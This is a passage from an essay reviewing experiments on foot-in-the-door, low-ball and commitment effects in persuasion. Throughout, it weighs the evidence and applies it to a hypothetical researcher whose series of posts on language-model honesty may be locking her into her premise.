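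The wider evidence on who should make the second request is less reliable than it looks. Burger's table of experiments with two different requesters correctly includes the lawn-sign experiment, but it also includes the 1966 survey experiment, in which one man made both calls. Isenberg and Brauer write that a different requester and a longer gap generally increase compliance, but their source is a meta-analysis of the low-ball technique, in which the requester gets agreement before revealing everything the request involves. Chartrand and colleagues provide more direct evidence, but from a single experiment.

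Ruth sets herself the task of writing her next post, so she has no obvious target for the resentment that made the immediate second request fail. She might well feel that resentment if an editor or funder asked her for a review the day after she delivered a long post.

### People who like to be consistent

The technique does not affect everyone equally. In 1995, Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire that measures preference for consistency, or how much people want their behaviour to fit what they have said and done before. High scorers tend to judge anything new against their existing attitudes, past behaviour and commitments. Only high scorers responded to the foot-in-the-door technique as consistency theories predict.

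Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, then tested the effect of drawing attention to the earlier favour. In their first study, of 102 undergraduates, the second request followed too quickly, which usually creates resistance. High scorers overcame this resistance and agreed more often if the researchers reminded them how helpful they had been. In the second study, of 178 undergraduates, the reminder again made high scorers more likely to agree, but low scorers who were reminded were less likely to agree than those who had never received the small request.

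Isenberg and Brauer say that reminding people of earlier commitments makes them more likely to comply. The results of Guadagno and colleagues suggest that this holds for some people and backfires with others. Critics who quote Ruth's third post back at her are giving her such a reminder. It may make her defend the post if she values consistency, or encourage her to abandon it if she prides herself on changing her mind.

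People also differ in self-concept clarity, or how definite and accessible their picture of themselves is. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter urging the US president to help homeless people. A few days later they phoned and asked for help with a food drive. Students with a clear self-concept were more likely to help if they had signed the letter, while students with an unclear one were less likely to help if they had signed. The pattern appeared again in a second study with different requests and another charity. In a third, students' self-ratings changed in a way that matched the pattern.

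Opposite reactions like these partly cancel out in an experiment's average, and Burger and Guadagno suggest they help explain why experiments on sequential requests so often disagree. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Rosanna Guadagno co-wrote both of these papers, and Cialdini co-wrote both of those on preference for consistency. Most participants were students, and dividing 102 people by personality and then by experimental condition leaves few in each group.

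Culture may matter as well. In 1999 Cialdini and colleagues asked students in the United States and Poland to think about either their own past responses to similar requests or those of their peers. The Americans were influenced more by their own past behaviour than the Poles were, and less by their peers' behaviour. Most of the difference came from how individualistic each student was, regardless of country. This fits the survey experiment's failure to replicate in Poland in 2003, but it doesn't explain why the same procedure worked in Ukraine that year.

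### Does a favour change how people see themselves?

Several of the results above support the self-perception explanation. People who are paid for the first favour can explain it by the money, so they have less reason to think of themselves as generous. Something similar happens when the requester is disabled, because people feel that anyone would help. In both cases the first favour does less to increase later agreement. But this evidence is indirect. To test the explanation directly, researchers have to measure how people see themselves after the first favour and check whether any change predicts their answer to the second request.

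Burger and Caldwell found that changes in the students' view of themselves statistically accounted for changes in how readily they volunteered. But Gorassini and Olson (1995), in *Does self-perception change explain the foot-in-the-door effect?*, had found no such link in two experiments. Approval for the first favour raised people's ratings of their own helpfulness, and hearing that everyone else was doing the favour too lowered them, but these changes did not predict who agreed to the large request. The women already rated themselves as more helpful than the men did, and that existing difference did predict agreement. A settled self-image may guide behaviour more than one that an experimenter has just altered.

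The findings may conflict because the same experimenter made both requests close together in the 1995 study. The kind of resistance that Chartrand and colleagues observed could have cancelled any benefit from a better self-image.

The findings also conflict on what people learn about themselves. Gorassini and Olson found that doing a favour made people feel more helpful but no more submissive. In Dolinski's 2000 experiment, it made them feel more submissive but no more altruistic. Burger and Caldwell traced the effect to only one part of their helpfulness scale, the part on giving support to others, and not to the parts on volunteering or compassion. With several scales to choose from, one could predict agreement by chance.

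Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, raised a more basic objection. The two requests in these experiments are an average of 4.4 days apart, and people keep receiving requests from everyone else during that time. To find out how many, he asked twelve female students to keep a diary for four days. They recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. In a second study, for three days, six women and six men sent him a text message each time someone asked them for something. They received 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%.

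At those rates, a typical participant would receive between 40 and 50 other requests in 4.4 days and refuse between 10 and 20 of them. If every favour made people feel helpful and every refusal made them feel unhelpful, their self-image would change several times a day, but research suggests that most people's self-image is fairly stable. The control group is a problem too, because its members have also been granting favours all week and should feel just as helpful as everyone else.

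A defender could answer that only similar requests count, so lending someone lecture notes wouldn't affect a person's response to a road safety campaign. Dolinski replies that in 1966 even a petition about keeping California beautiful made people more likely to accept a safe-driving sign. Many other experiments begin with a questionnaire, and nine of the twelve students who kept diaries for four days were asked to fill one in during that time. If people infer a general trait such as altruism, the subject of the request shouldn't matter much.

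He also doubts the measurements of self-image. Researchers have detected a change immediately after the first favour but not on a later day, when the second request usually comes. A questionnaire about altruism may also prompt the self-examination it is supposed to record, so people outside the laboratory might never examine themselves in this way.

In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, a review of this research, Gamian-Wilk (2017) argues that changes in self-image can increase compliance. She also presents evidence for two foot-in-the-door strategies that work by different mechanisms. If so, the self-perception explanation could be correct for only one of them.

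The outside requests recorded in the diaries can blur the effect of the experimental favour but don't bias it, because random assignment gives both groups about the same number of them. The favour would still have to stand out. If it were just one more among the roughly 30 granted that week, its effect would be too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. Signing a petition for the homeless probably does stand out among requests for the time or for change. But the diaries covered 24 students and counted every request equally, so we can't tell from them how many of the other requests were memorable enough to compete with it.

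Self-perception therefore seems likely to contribute when the first act is unusual and the person has no outside reason for it, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains the technique in general. Dolinski's objection is also weaker in Ruth's case. Her eight posts are laborious, all on one subject, and always available for her to reread, and the small favours she grants or refuses between them have nothing to do with whether honesty carries over to harder questions.

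### Conditions and the direction of their effect

Except where the table mentions the control group, each direction is relative to a small request made without the condition.

| Condition | Agreement to the target request | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target request continues the same task | Higher | Burger's largest main effect, about 20 points above controls without the 1980 study |
| The first task is more involving | Higher | Pooled results, but no effect of request size in the 1990 field experiment |
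| Nearly everyone refuses the first request | Lower | Pooled results |
| The person carries out the favour instead of only promising it | Probably higher | Pooled results, with mixed findings in single experiments |
| Someone calls the person helpful | Higher | Pooled results and Burger and Caldwell |
| The person receives money for the first favour | Lower | Pooled results and Burger and Caldwell |
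| The person hears that few others agree | Lower | Pooled results |
| The same requester immediately asks for a different favour | Lower than in the control group | Chartrand and colleagues, one experiment |
| The requester waits two days, or someone else asks | Higher than in the control group | Chartrand and colleagues, one experiment |
| The person strongly prefers consistency and receives a reminder of the first favour | Higher | Guadagno and colleagues, two student samples |
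| The person cares little for consistency and receives the same reminder | Lower than in the control group | Guadagno and colleagues, one student sample |
| The person has a clear self-concept | Higher | Burger and Guadagno, two studies |
| The person has an unclear self-concept | Lower than in the control group | Burger and Guadagno, two studies |

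## Sequences of more than two steps, and costs revealed late

Nearly all of these experiments use only two requests, while Ruth publishes eight posts. A modest effect could become very strong by the end of a series if each step adds to the effect of the earlier ones, but the number of posts hardly matters if the first step produces the whole effect.

### What compounding would mean

In Burger's pool of experiments, one small request multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.8, raising agreement from 28% to 41%. A second small request might multiply the odds by 1.8 again. The effect might instead halve with each additional request (measured on the logarithm of the odds), or the second request might have no effect.

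| Small requests before the large one | Each multiplies the odds by 1.8 | Each does half as much as the one before | Only the first has an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 56% | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 69% | 52% | 41% |
| 5 | 88% | 55% | 41% |
| 8 | 98% | 56% | 41% |

With full compounding, almost everyone agrees by the eighth step. If the effect halves each time, agreement never passes 56%, however long the sequence.

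Short sequences make it hard to find out which pattern is right. An experimenter who compared two small requests with one would need about 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting full compounding, and about 750 for the halving pattern. With five small requests, groups of about 200 would be enough to tell all three patterns apart.

The experimenter must also keep counting the people who drop out. Suppose that half the population has a 90% chance of agreeing to any request, the other half has a 30% chance, and agreeing never changes those chances. Then 60% agree to the first request. Of those people, 75% agree to the second. Of those who agreed to both, 84% agree to the third, and 88% of the remainder agree to the fourth. The rate rises only because reluctant people are more likely to drop out at each step, although the pattern looks like compounding.

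### Experiments with several small steps

A few researchers have added a second preparatory request. *Disrupt Pique Technique* (Jacob, Guéguen and colleagues, 2024) cites three such experiments: one by Morton Goldman and two colleagues in 1981, one by Dolinski in 2000, and a later one that tried to get students to stop smoking for 24 hours. In each, people were more likely to grant the final request after two preparatory requests than after one. Goldman's group thought the second favour strengthened self-perception by giving people more evidence that they were helpful.

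These results count against the idea that only the first step matters. They can't show that the effect compounds, because an effect that shrinks with each step would also make two requests work better than one. An extra request also prolongs the contact, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the exchange could explain some earlier results with combined techniques. The middle request may also be larger than the first, and larger first favours tend to work better. To rule out size as the explanation, an experiment needs a group that receives the middle request without the small one before it.

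*Communication engageante appliquée au tri sélectif* (Dupré, Meineri and Guéguen, 2014) reports a French study of household recycling in which people did one preparatory act, two that committed them weakly, or two that committed them more strongly. Everyone also received persuasive arguments. Six weeks later, all three groups reported that they had changed how they sorted their waste, and the change was greater when the acts were repeated and when they were more important. These results are self-reported, however, and someone who has twice declared support for recycling has more reason to say that she recycles, whether or not she does.

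*Repeating “Yes” in a First Request and Compliance with a Later Request* (Guéguen, Joule and colleagues, 2013) reports the longest sequence of small answers. A young woman stopped men in a French town and asked some of them eight short questions about odd jobs around the house. One group got questions that nearly everybody answers "yes" to, such as whether they had ever assembled a storage unit, and another got questions that nearly everybody answers "no" to, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater. She then asked every man to take home a 45-question survey on food.

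| Before the request to take the survey | Agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Eight "yes" answers | 83.3% (25 of 30) |
| Eight "no" answers | 60.0% (18 of 30) |
| No questions | 30.0% (9 of 30) |

Answering "no" eight times doubled the rate of agreement, so most of the gain apparently came from answering the questions at all. Answering "yes" added another 23 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 45, so the additional gain could be large or negligible.

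Dolinski points out that the researchers recorded only who agreed to take the survey, although they could easily have counted the envelopes that came back. The study also had no group that was asked questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as what time a man goes to bed. Without one, we can't tell whether saying "yes" raised agreement or saying "no" lowered it. He doubts that consistency explains the difference, because having assembled a storage unit doesn't oblige anyone to describe his diet. Repeating "yes" may make another "yes" come more easily for a minute or two. If so, the effect would have no bearing on posts published weeks apart.

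The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect grows with each answer, since nobody compared eight questions with two or four. It does weaken the finding by Chartrand and colleagues that people resist an immediate second request from the same person. The men in this experiment didn't resist, perhaps because two surveys in a row felt like one favour.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s had far more steps. He told participants they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. Whenever a man in the next room gave a wrong answer, the participant had to press a switch to give him an electric shock. There were 30 switches, each 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The man was working with Milgram and received no shocks. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined data from 21 versions of the experiment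 and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to the last switch.

In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert suggested that the gradual increase helped to produce this obedience. The first shock is barely noticeable, and each one after it is only slightly worse. A participant who has just given 150 volts has no obvious new reason to refuse 165, and refusing might mean admitting that he should have stopped earlier. Dolinski cites Gilbert for the point that new totalitarian regimes also seldom demand extremely immoral acts at the start, but increase their demands over time.

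The idea is plausible, but it had little direct support for a long time. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, called a "multiple foot-in-the-door" highly effective but conceded that nobody had yet shown that it explained Milgram's results. They cited two experiments for its effectiveness, Goldman's and one by Seligman, Miller and colleagues (1976). *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique*, the 1976 paper, reported a cumulative effect of a persuasive message and a small request, rather than of a series of requests.

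Milgram's participants also had other reasons to continue. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reviews several, including surprise at the task, identification with science and fear of a confrontation with the experimenter. A comparison between versions of the experiment supports the role of fear. An average of 11% continued to the end when they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, compared with 55% when stopping required a confrontation. The switches rose by 15 volts in both cases, so small steps alone were not enough to keep most people going. They could still have contributed, but comparing versions with the same steps can't show how much.

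A better test would have some participants start with a strong shock. *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2020) tested Gilbert's hypothesis in two studies. In their 2025 review, Grzyb and Dolinski listed it as only one of many explanations and defended Milgram's view that people who obey an authority stop feeling fully responsible for what they do.

There is no experimenter in Ruth's case, so the best-supported explanation for the obedience doesn't apply to her, but Gilbert's reasoning might. Her first post reports that honesty carried over to slightly harder questions, and her sixth relies on it carrying over to questions that no human can check. She might have rejected that claim if someone had put it to her in the first week, but she came to it in small steps.

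### Essays in the Korean War camps

During the Korean War, Chinese captors used gradual steps to get American prisoners to make political statements. Cialdini (2007), in *Influence*, uses this as an example of how small commitments grow. The captors began by asking a prisoner to agree with something very mild, for instance that the United States was not perfect. They might then ask him to list some of its faults and sign the list. Later he might read the list aloud in a discussion group, or expand it into an essay, which the camp could broadcast with his name attached. By then he had publicly helped the enemy. Cialdini argues that many prisoners adjusted their self-image to fit what they had done.

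The captors' sequence of requests resembles a series of posts more closely than any experiment with petitions does. Each step was a statement of opinion that elaborated on the one before, and the later statements were signed and public. But the prisoners also depended on their captors for food, medicine and safety. A prisoner may have signed the first essay, and a stronger one the next month, because he was hungry. There was no control group asked for the strongest essay straight away, so we can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of captivity.

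Writing such essays also rarely made a man a committed communist. Of the several thousand Americans who survived the camps, 21 refused to go home when the war ended, and some of those came back later. Some of the 21 may not have been converts, since a prisoner who had collaborated might have stayed because he feared punishment at home. The case is therefore much better evidence that people can be led gradually to say things than that they come to believe them permanently. Release also removed both the pressure on a prisoner and his audience, whereas an author keeps her audience and her old posts remain online under her name.

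### The low-ball technique

A foot-in-the-door sequence makes a separate request at each step, whereas the low-ball technique makes a single request more demanding after the person has agreed to it. For example, a car dealer agrees a price with a customer and then pretends to discover that the car must cost $500 more. If the technique works, more customers accept the higher price than would have if they had heard it at the start.

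Robert Cialdini and three colleagues published the first experiments in 1978. In one of them, students agreed to take part in a study and only then learned that it began at seven in the morning. In the end, 18 of 34 (53%) complied, compared with 7 of the 29 (24%) who knew the time before they decided.

*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published comparisons. Of the people who first agreed to a lower cost, 53.7% accepted the higher one, compared with 32.6% in the control groups. The odds ratio is 2.4 and the correlation is 0.21, compared with 1.8 and 0.14 for foot-in-the-door in Burger's earlier review. Pooling people across studies makes little difference here, since a weighted average of the differences within each study gives 22 percentage points instead of 21.

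Individual results vary widely. Joule (1987), in *Tabacco deprivation*, asked smokers to go without cigarettes for 18 hours, and 75% of those in the low-ball groups agreed, compared with 1 person in 24 in the control group. Four of the 19 comparisons found no gain, and all four had raised the cost by at least half. When Burger and Caputo pooled the five comparisons with increases that large, 27.6% of the low-ball groups and 35.5% of the control groups complied, a difference that could be due to chance.

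One of the studies varied the increase directly by asking for money for a cancer charity. Everyone faced a total of $2, but some people had first agreed to a smaller amount:

| First amount | Gave $2 in total |
| --- | --- |
| 50 cents | 10.8% |
| $1 | 18.9% |
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $2 from the start (control group) | 26.3% |

A big increase may look like a trick, or the first price may make the second seem unreasonable. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the trend is more convincing than any single figure, and the gain from the smallest increase could easily be luck.

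It is still unclear why people stick to a deal that has become worse. They may feel committed to the action itself, as Cialdini proposed. They may feel they owe something to the person they said yes to. In two studies by Burger and Richard Petty, the effect shrank or vanished when someone else announced the worse terms. Or people may worry about looking cheap or insincere. Burger and Tara Cornelius tested this in 2003 by interrupting some participants before they could answer the first request. People who had agreed aloud accepted the worse terms significantly more often than those who were interrupted. Agreement in the ordinary low-ball groups was 39.7% in one experiment, compared with 15.7% in the control group, and 77.6% in another, compared with 42.0%.

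Burger and Caputo note that this result fits all three explanations, because saying yes aloud could strengthen commitment to the action, commitment to the requester, or concern for appearances. Some of the interrupted people may also not have decided yet, in which case the experiment compared a public decision with no decision rather than a private one.

### Whether an agenda is more like a low-ball

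Research problems often turn out to be harder than they looked when someone announced a plan to solve them. When Ruth named her programme, she may have expected to test her premise in a few months on models she could afford. Later she learns that a fair test needs much larger models and several more years. Low-ball experiments create the same situation, in which the original favour becomes more demanding without anyone asking for a new one.

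The low-ball technique also works when the requester takes away an attractive feature of the deal instead of adding a drawback. This version may be even closer to Ruth's position, because the other group's result removes much of what made her programme worth starting. If she would have declined to start it under today's conditions, and continues only because she committed to it under better ones, her earlier announcement has weakened her response to bad news. However, these experiments measured only what people did, and Ruth could fully accept the new result and still keep working because she had promised to.

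It is less clear to whom she made the promise. If the technique depends on an obligation to the requester, she should feel little obligation to a problem that merely turns out to be difficult. She might feel much more obligated to her funder and her two collaborators.

Costs in research can also rise well beyond the 50% increase at which the technique seems to stop working. But they usually rise in stages, and five successive increases of 20% multiply the original cost by about 2.5. The standard procedure raises the cost only once, so these experiments don't show whether several small increases would succeed where one large increase fails.

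Burger and Petty found that people were more willing to accept the more demanding request if the experimenter had not let them carry out the first one, presumably because they still owed the favour. The low-ball technique is therefore a better model for announcing an agenda, which is a promise of future work, than for the posts Ruth has already finished. The finding also suggests she would be freer to stop if she published each result without promising the next instalment.

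The control group in a low-ball experiment hears the full cost before deciding. Ruth can at least ask herself whether she would announce the same programme today, knowing what it costs and what the other group found. In the pooled experiments, about two in five people who accepted the higher cost would have refused it at the start, assuming the technique put nobody off.

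## Cialdini's four conditions: active, public, effortful and freely chosen

In *Influence*, Cialdini argues that the commitments with the most lasting effect on people are those that change their self-image, and that a commitment is more likely to do this if it is active, public and effortful. He adds a fourth condition, that the person feels she chose the commitment freely, and calls this "more important than the other three combined".

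Ruth's posts meet all four of Cialdini's conditions. She writes them herself, publishes them under her name, works hard on each and could stop at any time. If Cialdini is right, publishing an agenda in instalments should bind its author about as firmly as any commitment can.

### How a commitment is supposed to change a self-image

Besides self-perception, Cialdini describes pressure from other people. Readers readily assume that an author believes what she has written, and she adjusts to their view of her. When Edward Jones and James Harris showed people an essay in favour of Fidel Castro, readers guessed that its author liked Castro even when they knew he had not chosen his side. Ruth's readers have better grounds for thinking she means what she writes, but they may still credit her with more certainty than she has.

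Cialdini also thinks that people who make such a commitment soon find new reasons for it, which can sustain the choice after the original reason has gone. Ruth started her programme because one small experiment worked. By the eighth post she can also cite the weaknesses of rival approaches and the low cost of her own, and she would still have those arguments if the first experiment turned out to be a fluke. They may be good arguments, since people also find new reasons for a position when it is correct.

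Cialdini's shorter accounts leave out effort. *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001), an article for managers, lists only the other three properties (active, public and voluntary), as does *The gentle science of persuasion, part four*, a Knowledge@W. P. Carey interview with him. He doesn't explain the omission. Perhaps effort is less useful to managers, who can easily ask an employee to write a memo but not to do something arduous.

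Both of the shorter accounts illustrate the three properties with an Israeli study from 1983. Researchers asked half the residents of an apartment complex to sign a petition for a recreation centre for disabled people, and almost all of them signed. Two weeks later, collectors asked everyone in the complex for donations. Of those who had signed, 92% gave money, compared with 53% of those who had never seen the petition. The result is impressive for the foot-in-the-door technique, but it provides little evidence about the three properties, because signing was active, public and voluntary all at once and the comparison group had made no commitment. The 39-point gap could have come from any one of the properties, or from the signers having already heard about the cause.

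Cialdini has also qualified his account of self-image. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini accept Gorassini and Olson's finding that feeling more helpful did not make people more willing to grant the larger request. They suggest that a changed self-image increases compliance only in people who also want to act consistently with it, either by temperament or because the situation draws attention to consistency. As support, they cite research in which children did not respond to the foot-in-the-door technique until about age six or seven, when they begin to understand that people have stable traits.

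This revision makes the theory harder to refute, since anyone can blame a failed experiment on participants who didn't care enough about consistency. But it also implies that the four properties should affect people much more if they score high on preference for consistency, and an experimenter could test that by giving everyone the questionnaire first.

### Active commitments

A person makes an active commitment by doing something, such as speaking, writing or ticking a box. The main experiments are in *On Doing the Decision* (1996), in which Delia Cioffi and Randy Garner asked undergraduates to volunteer for a university committee or an AIDS education project. Some students volunteered by affirming two statements on a form. Others got a form with two statements declining to take part, and volunteered by leaving them blank.

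All these volunteers had made the same decision, but those who had made it actively were more emphatic about it and gave more kinds of reasons for agreeing. The difference in emphasis was still there six weeks later in the committee study. In the AIDS study, how students had volunteered affected what they later did as well as what they said.

Cialdini reports that 74% of the volunteers who turned up for the AIDS project had signed up actively. This is a share of the people who came, not a turnout rate. If the two forms produced equal numbers of volunteers, the active ones were nearly three times as likely to turn up (74 divided by 26). If the active form produced more volunteers, the advantage was smaller.

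A second problem is that the experimenters could randomly assign the forms, but not who volunteered. A student who barely glanced at the page would count as a volunteer on the form that required no answer, but not on the other. Such students would probably have weak opinions about the project and poor attendance, even if filling in a form has no effect on anyone.

*Active Decisions and Pro-Social Behavior*, by Stutzer, Goette and Zehnder, reports a large field experiment that tested active choice in blood donation. The researchers asked each person to either agree or decline to give blood. This request substantially increased donations among people who had not yet fully formed a view. Being asked can make people think about giving blood for the first time as well as commit them to it, and the researchers' hypothesis includes both effects. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an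 explicit decision changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that commitment is the reason.

The restriction to people without settled views may matter for Ruth, who was least sure of her premise when she wrote her first post. If active statements mostly affect people who are still undecided, the first post or two would have most of the effect and the later ones would add little.

### Public commitments

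Cialdini's main evidence on public commitment is a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, in which students estimated the lengths of lines. One group wrote their estimates down, signed them and handed them in. Another group wrote theirs on an erasable pad and wiped it clean before anyone could see, and a third kept theirs in mind. The experimenters then gave everyone information suggesting that the first estimates were wrong, and a chance to change them. Students who had written nothing changed their estimates the most, those who had used the pad changed theirs less, and those who had signed and handed in their answers changed theirs the least.

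Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to measuring lock-in, because it compares how people respond to the same contrary information after different kinds of commitment. It is also some of the best evidence on active commitment. The students with the pads had no audience and left no lasting record, yet briefly writing down an answer made them less willing to change it. Ruth's unpublished drafts might have a similar effect.

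The difference between the pad and the signed sheet is harder to interpret because the signed answers were public and also lasted, while the answers on the pad disappeared. Cialdini thinks permanence is important because a person can't forget or deny what she has written by hand. Some of the apparent effect of publicity may therefore come from having a lasting record.

The stubborn students also weren't being unreasonable. Deutsch and Gerard used a version of Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which the contrary information is other people's wrong answers, so public commitment helped students resist a mistaken majority. It might also help a researcher with an unpopular but correct idea. We can't tell from this study whether it would make her resist a sound experiment just as firmly.

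In Cialdini's other example, mock juries of six or twelve people deciding a close case failed to reach a verdict more often when they voted by a show of hands than by secret ballot. Jurors who had raised their hands for one side seem to have been reluctant to be seen changing sides. But the experiment counted votes, and a juror may privately come to agree with the others while still voting against them. Ruth could be in the same position if her next paper defends a premise she no longer quite believes.

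Rhoads and Cialdini describe a study by Eva Pomerantz and two colleagues whose material is closer to a research dispute. The researchers found people strongly committed to their views on capital punishment and showed them a study that contradicted those views. The participants dismissed its arguments and attacked its methods, much as an author under criticism might. However, they already held their commitments when they arrived, and people with firm opinions on capital punishment may know more about it or have met similar studies before. Without assigning commitments at random, researchers can't tell how much of the hostility the commitment itself caused.

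Reviews add less support for publicity than they appear to. Isenberg and Brauer write that public commitments produce more compliance than private ones, because they make people more accountable, and that active commitments work better than passive ones. They cite a 1998 handbook chapter that Cialdini co-wrote for both claims, and Cioffi and Garner's paper as a second source for the claim about active commitments. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, reviewed research on commitments to environmentally friendly behaviour and described the results as mixed. If the benefit of commitment varies that much, a few successful public pledges can't establish that publicity made them succeed.

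### Public gestures and private work

A public act could also reduce later effort, because someone who wears a charity's badge may immediately get credit for supporting it. The blood-donation badge experiment could not settle whether this happens among people who are thinking about the impression they make.

Such an effect would not necessarily contradict Cialdini. One of his examples is a woman who gave up smoking by sending signed cards to everyone whose respect she wanted, promising never to smoke again. She could win their respect only by keeping the promise, since any of them might see her with a cigarette. A badge impresses people at once, and nobody checks what the wearer does next. Publicity should therefore bind people more firmly when the audience can see whether they follow through than when the announcement alone wins approval.

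The experiments also measure different things. Deutsch and Gerard's students only had to keep an answer they had already given, which takes no work, whereas volunteers have to give up their time. A person could easily become more stubborn about a claim while doing less for the cause behind it.

Ruth might do both. Naming her programme makes her known as the researcher who works on honesty before she has run the difficult experiments. She could then defend her premise vigorously in the comments while putting off the test that might refute it. If her announcement described the test and gave a date, it would be more like the smoker's cards, because readers would notice if the results never appeared.

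### Effortful commitments

The evidence on effort comes mainly from experiments on initiation. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited college women to join a group that discussed sex. Some first had to go through a severely embarrassing ceremony, while others had a mild one or none. The experimenters had coached the group's members to be as worthless and uninteresting as possible, but the women who had gone through the severe ceremony rated the group and its discussions much more highly than the others did.

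Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson obtained a similar result in 1966 with electric shocks instead of embarrassment. According to Cialdini, the more shock a woman received in her initiation, the more interesting, intelligent and desirable she later found the group. The usual explanation is that people don't like to think they have suffered for nothing, so they raise their opinion of what they got in return.

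Cialdini also cites a study of 54 tribal cultures, where the groups with the harshest initiations also had the most solidarity. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a close-knit group may be able to demand more of new members.

An embarrassing ceremony doesn't teach anyone whether a discussion group is worth joining, so any rise in the experiments' ratings must be a bias of some kind. Ruth's weeks of work on each post, however, also taught her about language models, and she may value her agenda more because she understands it better. To isolate the effect of effort, we would have to compare her with an author who learned the same things with less trouble. Suppose two people write identical posts, but one has to retype every equation three times because of bad software. If she ends up more attached to her conclusions than her colleague, the extra effort explains the difference.

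The experiments also measured how much people liked a group, not how they answered criticism of it or whether they agreed to do more for it. Foot-in-the-door studies come closer to measuring whether people agree to do more, but their results conflict on whether a more demanding first favour has more effect.

Effort matters especially in a series of posts because it accumulates. Ruth's eighth post is no more active or voluntary than her first, but by then she has done eight times as much work. If effort strengthens commitment, this is a reason to expect lock-in to grow with each post. Unfortunately, the evidence that effort has this effect comes from single unpleasant experiences rather than work spread over many months.

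### Freely chosen commitments

Cialdini introduces free choice by asking why American student fraternities put new members through exhausting and humiliating rituals but almost never through unpleasant community service, which would also take plenty of effort and would improve their reputation. He argues that a student who had scrubbed bedpans could tell himself he did it for the patients. Fraternities want new members to have no such excuse, so that they have to conclude they did it for the fraternity. He gives the same explanation for the small prizes in the prison-camp essay contests, since a prisoner offered a warm coat could have told himself he wrote the essay only for the coat.

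Cialdini relies on a 1965 experiment by Jonathan Freedman. Freedman showed boys in the second to fourth grades five toys, including an expensive battery-powered robot, and told them it was wrong to play with the robot. He warned one group that he would be very angry and would do something about it if they disobeyed. The other group heard no threat. After he left the room, 21 of the 22 boys in each group left the robot alone.

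About six weeks later, a woman who did not mention Freedman brought the boys back to the same room and said they could play with anything. Of the threatened boys who now played with a toy, 77% chose the robot, compared with only 33% in the other group. Cialdini concludes that the boys who had not been threatened took responsibility for their earlier restraint and came to believe they didn't want to play with the robot.

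The delay and the change of experimenter make this experiment more convincing than most in this literature, but it was small. With roughly 22 boys in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from under 20 percentage points to about 70. The experiment also tested the effect of threats, and an adult told even the unthreatened boys what was wrong. The result is therefore clearer evidence that heavy pressure can prevent a lasting change than it is of what free choice contributes.

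The earlier findings conflict on whether milder differences in freedom matter. Paying people for a first favour weakens its effect, as Cialdini would expect, but reminding them that they may refuse had no clear effect in the most reliable studies. His account is about changes of opinion, and neither finding involves one.

### A large test of free choice

Psychologists have usually studied how free choice affects opinion through induced compliance, in which they get people to argue for something they oppose and then ask for their opinion. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs. People who had no choice don't need to, because they can say that somebody made them do it. Those who wrote freely should therefore end up more favourable to the position than those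 who had no choice.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations with only ten people in each group. Vaidis and colleagues recruited 4,898 students and settled their analysis before collecting any data.

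At most universities, the students learned that a committee was considering a large increase in tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. The experimenters assigned them to one of three groups. They asked the first group to write arguments in favour of the increase, but reminded them that it was "completely up to you". These students had to agree aloud and sign a form saying that they would get their course credit or payment whether or not they wrote anything. The experimenters simply told the second group to begin writing arguments for the increase. The third group was free to refuse, like the first, but wrote about other subjects that a committee might look into. Everyone wrote for no more than five minutes. Afterwards they all rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

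| Average score | Free to refuse, argued for the increase | Told to argue for the increase | Free to refuse, wrote on other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier rating | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students in the first group feel much freer than those in the second, but the two groups' opinions were practically the same. The difference in opinion was −0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, whereas earlier meta-analyses had put the average effect at 0.5 or 0.8. Excluding students who had refused to write or had ignored the instructions did not change the conclusion.

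Students who wrote in favour of the increase were more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else, by a modest 0.26 standard deviations. Support also rose by about half a point in the group that wrote on other subjects, so writing in favour accounts for only about half of the one-point rise. The average student was still firmly opposed afterwards.

The pattern of discomfort was also unexpected. Students who argued for the increase felt more conflicted than those who didn't, which fits dissonance theory, but they felt equally conflicted whether or not they had a choice. Among those who had chosen freely, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the increase afterwards. If discomfort leads people to change their minds, the opposite seems likelier, although relief after doing so could also make the discomfort harder to detect.

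### The critics and the reply

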